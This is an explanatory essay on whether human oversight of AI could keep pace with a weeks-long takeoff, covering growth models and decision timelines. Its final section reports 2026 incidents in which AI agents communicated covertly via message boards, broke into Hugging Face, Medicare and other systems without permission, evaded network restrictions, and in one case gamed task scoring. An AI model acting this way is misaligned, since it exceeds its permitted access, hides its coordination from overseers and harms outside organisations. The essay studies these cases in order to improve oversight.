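# Human oversight and deliberation when AI capabilities rise over weeks rather than years

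## What must be decided when AI improves within weeks

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people can examine what an AI system does, correct it, stop it, or refuse to give it a task. This takes time, because a safety team has to run tests and read the results, a board has to meet, and a ministry has to consult its lawyers. When new generations of AI systems arrive many months apart, people can usually finish arguing about one before the next appears. If AI systems took over improving AI, that interval might shrink to weeks. People would then have to decide within days which uses of a powerful new system to allow and when to halt development altogether. Researchers disagree about whether this will happen and whether people could keep up if it did.

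### AI that does AI research

Much AI research is done at a computer, where researchers think of a change to how a system learns, write the code, run an experiment, read the results and choose what to try next. AI research automation means handing these tasks to AI systems, starting with single tasks such as writing code and perhaps ending with the whole cycle. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability is the degree to which AI speeds up AI research. The report, which language models drafted and staff at the American policy institute RAND checked, adds that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative systems emerge in the late 2020s.

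The argument behind this worry is about as old as the field. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The term now means a sharp acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI doing AI research, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good had already used the word "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), where he wrote that utopia or extermination would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. That advice is about preparation and doesn't cover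 what people should decide once the explosion has begun.

Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" come, which is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the point as a ratio in his book Superintelligence (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, part of a reading guide to the book, gives it as follows:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

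Optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard that is to do. Automation raises optimization power, but progress still slows if recalcitrance rises faster. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe a case in which a first generation of digital researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that second generation manages only a 1.5-fold gain, so the burst ends almost immediately. For a sustained explosion, every doubling of research effort has to yield at least a doubling of performance, many times in a row. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance that AI progress would accelerate this way.

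A takeoff is the rise from roughly human-level AI to far greater capability. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He wrote of the fast case, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." These classes leave out weeks. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, count months, weeks or days as fast. For questions of oversight, it is most useful to define a fast takeoff similarly, as one that takes weeks or months. If a takeoff lasted minutes, nobody would have time to decide anything, and only earlier preparations would matter. Ordinary politics could probably cope with one that lasted decades. In a takeoff lasting weeks, people could still make decisions, but they would have to make them quickly.

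### Protective uses of AI

Some of the decisions would be about products. The harder ones would be about protective uses of AI, in which people use a powerful AI system to reduce a serious danger. These uses range from fairly tame to extreme.

Automated alignment research is one of the less risky uses of AI. In it, AI systems look for ways to make other AI systems, often their own successors, reliably do what people intend. People can inspect the output, which is mostly text and code, before anyone relies on it, but a subtle flaw could still do great damage if a company trained its next model on the result. Using AI to monitor other AI is riskier. A company has one system check the actions of its others and flag or block whatever looks suspicious. If the monitor has the same blind spots as the systems it checks, the company is worse off than it thinks, because its staff have stopped checking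 those actions themselves.

Finding and patching software flaws means letting the AI work on systems outside the company. An AI that can find flaws in a hospital's or a power grid's software before attackers do has an attacker's skills, and permission to search lets it compile a list of ways to break in. A bad patch can also shut down the service. The most drastic use would be to stop others from building dangerous systems, for example through an AI-run operation to disable a rival's data centres. That might amount to an act of war, and the person approving it might have little evidence that the danger was real beyond what the developer or the AI told them.

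When AI is used for protection, a delay can do harm, as can a wrong approval. Waiting is usually safer with an ordinary product release. If a company holds back a new chatbot for a month of testing, it loses some sales and its customers keep using the old one. But if a committee spends three weeks deciding whether an AI system may search hospital software for flaws, someone who has a similar system and needs no approval may find them first. Good's paper opens with an extreme version of this argument, that the survival of man depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a more modest case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, that getting useful AI help even a few months sooner during such a period could mean having it before the problem arrives.

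Delay can do real harm, but anyone who wants permission to act can claim that waiting is dangerous, and a system's developer will often have commercial reasons to do so. This claim is hardest to check when it is used to justify drastic action against others, where a mistake would do the most harm. Any rule for weighing delay against error has to account for these problems.

### Who decides, and in what steps

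Four groups would share these decisions. Safety teams inside AI companies test the systems and normally see the results first. Outside evaluators, at public institutes or independent organisations, test the same systems with less of a stake in the results, but depend on the company for access. Company leaders and boards can approve, refuse or halt. Many work under a safety framework, a company's published rules linking levels of AI capability to required safeguards. Governments can overrule companies on their own territory and, unlike boards, can also bind a company's competitors. Only a government might have the standing to authorise drastic action against other developers.

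A decision about a new model has five stages, whoever makes it. Someone has to notice that the model can do something its predecessor could not. Someone then has to assess what follows from that, perhaps by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated step. Someone with authority decides what to do, engineers or officials act on the decision, and later somebody reviews whether it was right.

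Response time is the time from an event to an action that changes its outcome, so it is the sum of the first four steps. Suppose noticing takes four days, assessing ten, deciding three and acting one. The total is eighteen days, and it would still be fifteen if the board decided instantly. If a new model arrives every two weeks, the decision will concern a system that the company has already replaced. Review is not part of response time, but it also becomes harder, because the next decision may be due before anyone knows how the last one turned out.

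People can shorten the process by settling part of it beforehand. They can set a trigger condition, which is a measurable condition that starts a named action when it is met, and a default action, which is what happens if nobody decides before the deadline. They can also hand more of the assessment to AI, but this risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. When people are in a hurry, this can become rubber-stamping, where they formally approve a proposal without forming their own judgement. An organisation may therefore commit to keeping certain decisions, called non-delegable decisions, with humans however capable its AI becomes.

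### Why institutions may fall behind

The best-known argument that people will struggle to keep up with rapid AI progress comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse, who ask the reader to imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 packed into ten years. In this compressed history, the first footprints on the moon come less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatum.

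Taken literally, the comparison proves nothing, as its inventors point out. If everything ran ten times faster, Kennedy would think ten times faster too, and history would take the same course. Their argument depends on technology speeding up while human thought, learning and conversation barely do, and while many institutions keep to fixed schedules. So they offer a second version, in which the century's technology arrives at its historical pace but everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

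MacAskill and Moorhouse give the American drug regulator as an example of a fixed schedule. Its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The wait delayed the protection the vaccine offered. The notice rule accounts for only about half of that month, and a government can change it, but can't so easily change how fast a person can read and understand a safety case. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help significantly, but still think that human brains and institutional calendars will limit the speed of good decisions.

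Their scenario of a century's progress in a decade is a tenfold acceleration, which is also slower than a fast takeoff. If AI developers made a year's progress in two weeks, the acceleration would be about 26-fold, and thirteen days would shrink to twelve hours.

### What Robert Kennedy wrote

To show that speed would have changed the decision itself, MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, who took part in the deliberations. In an interview, *Will MacAskill on AI causing a "century in a decade"*, MacAskill gives the remark as a contrast between 24 hours and "the 13 days they had". The source is *Thirteen Days* (1969), Kennedy's posthumous memoir. He wrote there that if he and the other advisers had had to decide in twenty-four hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks". (The 2025 paper prints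 "far more risks", a harmless slip.)

Kennedy's sentence contains another condition, which the paper's quotation leaves out: "If our deliberations had been publicized". He was praising time to work in secret, and that lasted about six days. The CIA briefed the president's advisers on 16 October, and by 22 October the Soviet ambassador was leaving the State Department with an American diplomatic note. The fair comparison is therefore between one day and about six. The figure of thirteen days is the length of the whole crisis and the title of the book, and it does not appear in the sentence.

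The remark has some support. Kennedy recalled that the general feeling early on favoured an air strike on the missile sites. *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012), a Christian Science Monitor article by the Harvard scholar Graham Allison based on Robert Kennedy's papers, reports that Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have chosen a strike and then an invasion if forced to choose within 48 hours. Allison thinks the Soviet commander would almost certainly have responded with about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, which the president did not know were on the island. But this is largely one participant's word about something that never happened, and *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007), a historical reassessment, traces the heroic picture of his role to this same memoir. A forced early choice would probably have been worse, but one crisis cannot show how many days are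 enough.

Kennedy drew a less gloomy lesson than his later readers. He thought that in most great crises there is, "perhaps surprisingly", time to deliberate. He also thought that time alone was not enough, because he had often watched advisers adjust their opinions to what the president wished to hear. Waiting was also risky in 1962, because work continued on the missile sites while the advisers talked. The president chose a naval blockade, a limited step that, as the British prime minister Harold Macmillan wrote in his introduction to the memoir, gave the Americans time to prepare and the Soviet government a chance to retreat.

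### Why better AI cannot take every decision later

A sceptic might reply that people should focus only on alignment. If superintelligent AI is misaligned, no other decision will matter, and if it is aligned, it can make the other decisions better than people can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They say there is little point in investing more in the manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster.

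They object that some problems arrive before the AI that could solve them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize a company or a country, and would then control the more capable AI that came afterwards. Some opportunities also close early. Treaties and new institutions take years to negotiate, and rivals can more easily agree to share power while none of them knows who will win. Each of five rivals may prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future to a one-in-five chance of all of it, but once one of them has won, it has no reason to sign. Even when advanced AI could give good advice, officials may not use it, because procurement or privacy rules prevent them from consulting it or because they have had no time to learn when to trust it.

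The difficulty is more immediate for protective uses. A safety team deciding whether to trust a system with monitoring or cyber defence cannot settle the question by asking that system. Waiting for a better AI adviser does not solve the problem, because someone must first decide whether to build it, with help only from existing AI.

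## How much time a fast takeoff would leave

The time people would have for these decisions depends on how fast AI improves once AI systems do the research. Nobody has observed this, so researchers estimate it with models that economists first used to explain economic growth. The central quantity in these models is the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles each time research effort doubles.

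Improvements may get harder to find, as the previous section explained, but better AI also enlarges the workforce that looks for them. A developer whose software becomes twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the added difficulty, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and progress continues at a steady rate. If r is below 1, improvements get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows.

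*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses r to estimate how fast a takeoff could be. The group includes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They take their values of r from a 2025 analysis by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are wide, and in two of the three subfields they extend below 1, in one case to 0.38.

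The estimates may also be biased in both directions. The data come from years when computing power grew quickly, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from the added computing power, which would make r too high. Two other features of most estimates could make r too low. They leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its initial training, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, although a brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

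### From r to a pace

To turn r into a speed, Chan and colleagues split it in two. One number, λ, measures how much faster progress goes when more researchers work at once. The other, β, measures how much harder new ideas are to find as the software improves, and r is λ divided by β. They assume that AI does all the research, so that the workforce grows in step with the quality of the software, A. This gives

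*growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)*

where c is a constant. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training in about 4.5 months. The second doubling would therefore take 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth a little over two weeks. Together the nine doublings take about 17 months, and at the end of them progress is more than ten times faster than it is today.

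This holds only if AI research is fully automated at the start, r stays constant, and no other bottleneck appears. Most of the acceleration also comes late. Under the same formula, the pace takes more than nine months to double, then rises from two to ten times today's pace in the next eight months.

The calculation has two weak points. If r stayed constant, software quality would become infinite less than two months after the tenfold mark, so r has to fall at some point, as Chan and colleagues agree. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually cap λ at 1, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. Setting λ to 1 and keeping r the same increases the 17 months to about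 23.

"Progress" here also means progress in software alone, while today's AI improves partly because developers use more compute (computing power) every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the compute used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If compute kept growing at that rate while software progress sped up tenfold, the two together would advance about six times faster than now. A year of combined progress would then take nearly nine weeks instead of five, which is still very fast but gives decision-makers about a month more.

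### What the pace means for a calendar

The table converts several speeds into decision time. The 18-day response is the example from the previous section.

| Pace compared with today | A year of progress takes | Progress between quarterly board meetings | A four-month doubling takes | Progress during an 18-day response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 12 months | 3 months | 4 months | 18 days |
| 3 times | 4 months | 9 months | 41 days | 8 weeks |
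| 10 times | 5 weeks | 2.5 years | 12 days | 6 months |
| 26 times | 2 weeks | 6.5 years | 5 days | 15 months |

At ten times today's pace, AI would make 2.5 years of progress between a board's quarterly meetings, roughly the gap between the releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. A board that approved safeguards for the older model at one meeting would find the newer one already in use at the next. If a safety team needed 18 days to respond to a problem, AI would make about six months of progress in that time.

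The conversion is crude, since most improvements need no decision from a board. A board needs to decide when AI crosses a threshold that changes what people should allow, and these thresholds are unevenly spaced. An ability that doubles every 12 days might cross several in a month and then none for a while.

### Whether thought can replace experiments

The best-developed argument against such speed is that AI researchers might not have enough compute to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the few thousand people such companies employ. But if millions of AI researchers had to share the chips that a few thousand people use for experiments today, many of them might spend most of their time waiting for chips.

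Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how serious this is by estimating the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, written σ. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more research labour, for instance by designing better small experiments. If σ is below 1, extra researchers soon become useless without extra chips. In that case, software alone could sustain an explosion only if new ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

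A study of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek measured how far each company shifted towards compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. It used these shifts to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. The first economic model gave a σ of 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are good substitutes. But an idea that works in a small AI model may fail in a large one, so the second economic model counted how many experiments near the size of the largest AI models a company could afford. It gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace these experiments at all.

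The dispute about compute thus depends on how large an experiment has to be, and 27 yearly observations from four companies cannot settle that. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10. An error in the ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, the second result could be badly off, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. More efficient software wouldn't remove the bottleneck by itself. It lets developers run experiments with less compute, but it also lets them train larger models, which need larger experiments.

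### The time each generation takes

A second objection is based on the length of training runs, which can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would span as much progress as 2.5 years do now. If every generation of AI needed a new run of that length, new generations couldn't arrive every two weeks, however clever the AI researchers were.

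*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives this objection a mathematical form. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He illustrates it with a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time like this only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, which is impossible if it has any fixed minimum, however small.

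Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that a loop can take. Some loops take seconds, such as rewriting the software tools around a model, but they cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Designing a better way to train a model from scratch takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that progress would rise from its present exponential rate to a much faster one, stay there for a time, and then level off as it reached other limits.

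This is less reassuring for oversight than it sounds, because each generation can improve on the last by a larger factor even if the generation time is fixed. A company that finished one major training run every three months might face only four big decisions a year, but each would concern a larger jump, and staff would have little experience with systems of intermediate ability. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training, and those changes may attract less attention than a new release. Ord himself warns that a tenfold speed-up without an explosion would produce a decade of progress each year and bring many of the same dangers.

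His argument also implies that an explosion would be hard to recognise. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the third. Growth that continued in this pattern would never become infinite, even though these months look like the start of a runaway process. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions, no measurement over a limited stretch can confirm or rule out an explosion. So even with good data, a safety team might not know in the first months which kind of acceleration it was watching.

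### Tasks that AI does badly

AI may also speed up some parts of research and leave others almost unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a burst of progress that then stalls. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's compute use to zero, the total falls by only half. After that, further progress depends on whoever is working on the other process.

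How much this matters depends on how quickly the list of human-only tasks shrinks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models better technology as both raising the research output that AI gets from each unit of compute and reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. It deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so a favourable result wouldn't answer Whitfill and Wu's argument. Chan and colleagues also believe that sufficiently fast automation could overcome the hard tasks, but concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard.

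The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, illustrates diminishing returns. Programmers have made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, set six AI models to work on a highly optimised version from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions. Human progress was also slow by then, at roughly 16 hours of work for each one per cent gain, and most of those hours went into ideas that failed. The result suggests that AI agents can't simply extend a long run of human improvements. It is weaker evidence about open problems where the easy ideas haven't been tried, and one small model doesn't represent a company's whole research programme well.

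### Where the feedback loop stands now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. In past data, making software about 2.7 times more efficient has the same effect as adding about 6.5 points. If the return to research is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 6.5 points raise research productivity about 2.7-fold, or roughly 15 per cent per point.

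The best available figure is lower, at about 9 per cent a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and spreading the fourfold gain over those points gives the 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it appears to be getting stronger.

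This conclusion is more fragile than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes it seem. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. With a return of 1.4, about the average that Chan and colleagues use, the threshold drops to 11 per cent. With 1.9, it drops to about 8 per cent, below the survey's 9 per cent. This comparison is rough because the two papers define research effort differently. An average over 16 points would also hide any recent rise. "Not yet" still seems fair, mainly because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

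Other evidence from inside the companies suggests rapid automation but doesn't show how much faster research has become. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own report that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Delegating a quarter of the work doesn't make research a quarter faster, and the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over.

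Outsiders have had trouble checking such claims. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind it was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. If that objection is right, the 17-month calculation would leave out part of the speed-up, because it starts counting only at full automation.

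### The date of a takeoff and its speed

In public debate, people often confuse when a takeoff might start with how fast it would go. The start date determines how many years people have to prepare, while the speed determines how many days they have for each decision once the takeoff begins. Someone could expect human-level AI in 2045 with a takeoff lasting a few months, or in 2028 with a takeoff lasting a decade.

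Forecasts vary widely for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work as well as people. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on compute trends put their central estimates in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The wording of a question alone can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey also predates companies' more recent automation of AI research.

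None of these is a forecast of when AI will take over AI research. AI research could be automated much earlier than most jobs, because the work is digital and often has clear measures of success. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Ord is more doubtful. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion.

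In a pilot study by METR in August 2025, participants estimated the chance that by 2029 there would be a threefold acceleration in effective compute, which combines software efficiency with computing power. The median was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. These estimates mix whether such an acceleration will happen with when, because a participant who gave a low answer could have thought it unlikely ever to happen or only unlikely by 2029. The figures are also more than a year old, and most of the automation that Anthropic reports came later.

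A later takeoff would give governments and companies years to train people and agree on rules, which would help a great deal, but it wouldn't necessarily make the decisions easier. Chips would keep accumulating in the meantime, so the first AI able to do all the AI research might start with far more copies of itself than it could run today.

### How long people would have under each view

If Chan and colleagues' calculation is roughly right, the first nine months after full automation would be the most useful, because AI progress would be less than twice as fast as today and a board could still meet, argue and change its mind. By the second year, boards and safety teams would have days for decisions that now take them weeks. Year-long negotiations over new rules would have to start before the acceleration was obvious.

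If experiments or hard-to-automate tasks slow AI development, progress is more likely to spurt for some months and then slow down. At three times today's pace, a company could probably cope by meeting monthly instead of quarterly and keeping more evaluators on call. But it could not count on the slowdown, because a spurt and an explosion may have similar growth rates at first.

Ord's long training runs would leave weeks or months between major decisions, which is enough time to test a model properly if evaluators get access before the run ends. Speed would also differ between fields, because AI can check its own work quickly in software and mathematics, while biology often requires slow physical experiments. Decisions about searching for software flaws or automating alignment research may therefore have to be made within days, while decisions about medicines and vaccines may still allow months.

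## How long decisions took in the incidents of 2026

Whether people could make these decisions within days depends partly on how long the decisions take now. In 2026 several AI companies discovered that their systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission, and some published enough dates to time each step of the response.

All of these incidents involved AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In the best documented case, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the table, "noticed" is when somebody at the AI company first saw signs of the behaviour, and "understood" is when the company knew what its agents had done. A dash means the cited accounts give no date.

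| Event | Noticed | Understood | Contained | Outsiders told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents exchange messages and reach the internet, from 12 May | About 26 May | July, after the attack | Partly on 5 July, but agents returned on 8 July | Message board on 5 August, May sighting on 26 August |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | 20–29 July | Hugging Face on 20 July, public on 21 July |
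| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | August | — | — | Australian government on 10 September |
| OpenAI agent reaches an outside chatbot, September | Within 15 minutes | Human review began 3 minutes later | 2.5 hours after that | Public report by 25 September |
| Anthropic models enter real systems in three incidents, from April | After 21 July | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems | — | — | — | Press report on 18 September |

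### The warnings before the attack

The trouble at OpenAI began two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report, agents in a training run began leaving notes for one another on 12 May, on an internal service intended for something else. By 26 May, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. An OpenAI team noticed both at about that time, and the work continued.

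On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff traced it to an evaluation of AI agents' hacking skills and found that the agents were using a service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the service out, and on 5 July staff discovered signs that an intruder had administrator control of it. They took it offline the same day, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July with new protections. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet with a new message board, and three days later they began breaking into Hugging Face.

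People looked at the behaviour three times before the attack, which came two weeks after the June alarm. They could detect the activity and could have stopped the run, but they were slow to understand what was happening. Staff closed particular security holes in early July, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered that agents were writing to one another.

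Commentators disagree about how much the staff understood. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, claims that a team saw the message board in late May and decided not to intervene or tell its superiors. OpenAI writes only that the team observed the activity, and concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. A stricter rule about what staff must report might have helped if the team chose to keep quiet, but if nobody grasped what the notes meant, the team might not have thought the rule applied.

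The independent reviewers could not settle this. OpenAI asked the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the days from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). However, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations found that engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026).

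### After the alarm of 19 July

Hugging Face found the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, states that the intruder spread through the company's systems over a weekend and that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The attack began on Saturday 11 July, which suggests a delay of about two days or more. The weekend may have added to the delay, as Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

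Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 logged events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the commercial models it tried would not process real attack code, so it switched to an openly available model on its own machines. AI can evidently make assessing an incident much faster, but a team loses some of the time saved if it has to find out during an emergency which models will do the work.

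On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It had not yet connected the attack with its own agents. An alarm on 19 July started the investigation that led to those agents. On 20 July the two companies compared evidence and found that the same stolen credentials and outside account appeared in both investigations. OpenAI told the public the next day. Getting from the alarm to the explanation took only about a day, but this depended on Hugging Face having noticed the attack, kept good records and answered quickly.

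Containment took longer. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation at once, but did not report until 23 July that all work with that family of models had been shut down. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July, ten days after the alarm, it found and shut down one more version from the same family. A company with many versions of a model needs an up-to-date list of them to be sure it has stopped them all.

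### Slow to notice and slow to tell

At Anthropic, the slow step was noticing the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models got into real computer systems during tests, because another organisation's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the evaluations back to April. In most evaluations, Anthropic had checked only a sample of the transcripts (records of what an agent did), and only after the test was over.

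OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look again. It searched roughly 141,000 transcripts, as Rosenbacke and colleagues report, and announced the three incidents on 30 July. It later found a fourth. The search took about nine days and found events that nobody had noticed since the spring. Anthropic could probably have run it sooner if it had seen a reason to.

In the Australian case, both detection and disclosure were slow. An OpenAI agent reportedly got into the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event and at least ten days after learning of it. In the meantime, OpenAI had information that the Australian authorities could have used to look for damage and close the security gap.

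TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another late disclosure. An OpenAI model had turned a German wiki page into a message board for agents, and OpenAI did not disclose this while it was dealing with the Hugging Face attack. One incident may have slowed the company's handling of another. That would happen more often in a fast takeoff, when serious incidents could come closer together. OpenAI is now working on a framework for disclosing incidents like the one on the wiki.

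The Google case provides little evidence about response times. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites a Reuters article of 18 September about a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini had hacked three companies. The publication date doesn't establish when Google found out or what it did.

### A response in under three hours

The fastest response in the table came in September, when an OpenAI agent got round network restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. According to company times quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Nearly nine-tenths of the time passed after the review began. Pistillo and colleagues also report that OpenAI expects its staff either to dismiss a flag quickly or to pause the agent within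 30 minutes. If that rule applied to this run, staff exceeded the limit by two hours.

Anthropic had done something similar in February, when it noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was learning to fool the scoring of its tasks and discarded three days of training to remove the behavior. In both cases staff knew roughly what to look for and could deal with the problem by stopping or rewinding a single run. The message board in May was probably unfamiliar to the people who saw it.

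In a fast takeoff at the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculated, the 55 days between the sighting in late May and the explanation on 20 July would span a year and a half of progress, while the September response would span little more than a day of progress. Companies might therefore keep up with kinds of misbehaviour they already know but fall far behind on the first case of a new kind.

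These few cases are a skewed sample. They exclude incidents that nobody has noticed, so the true delays may be longer than the published ones. But quick and harmless interventions rarely make the news, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both tightened their monitoring and paused some of their work since July. The conversion to a tenfold pace also assumes that staff would get no faster, which Hugging Face's use of AI gives some reason to doubt.

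### The oversight gap

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a way to sort these failures. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The oversight gap is the shortfall:

*oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved*

They distinguish the oversight an organisation achieves from its capacity for oversight, which is the expertise, staff and tools it could draw on. An organisation with plenty of capacity can still skip checks to save time or money, or through negligence.

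Automating AI research could widen the gap or narrow it. Agents leave detailed logs, and a company can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. AI can also help build monitoring tools and take over routine work, which gives researchers more time for oversight, though they may spend it making AI more capable. But automated researchers produce far more code and experiments for people to check, and each decision matters more if the next model is a bigger jump in capability. People who no longer do the research themselves may also lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

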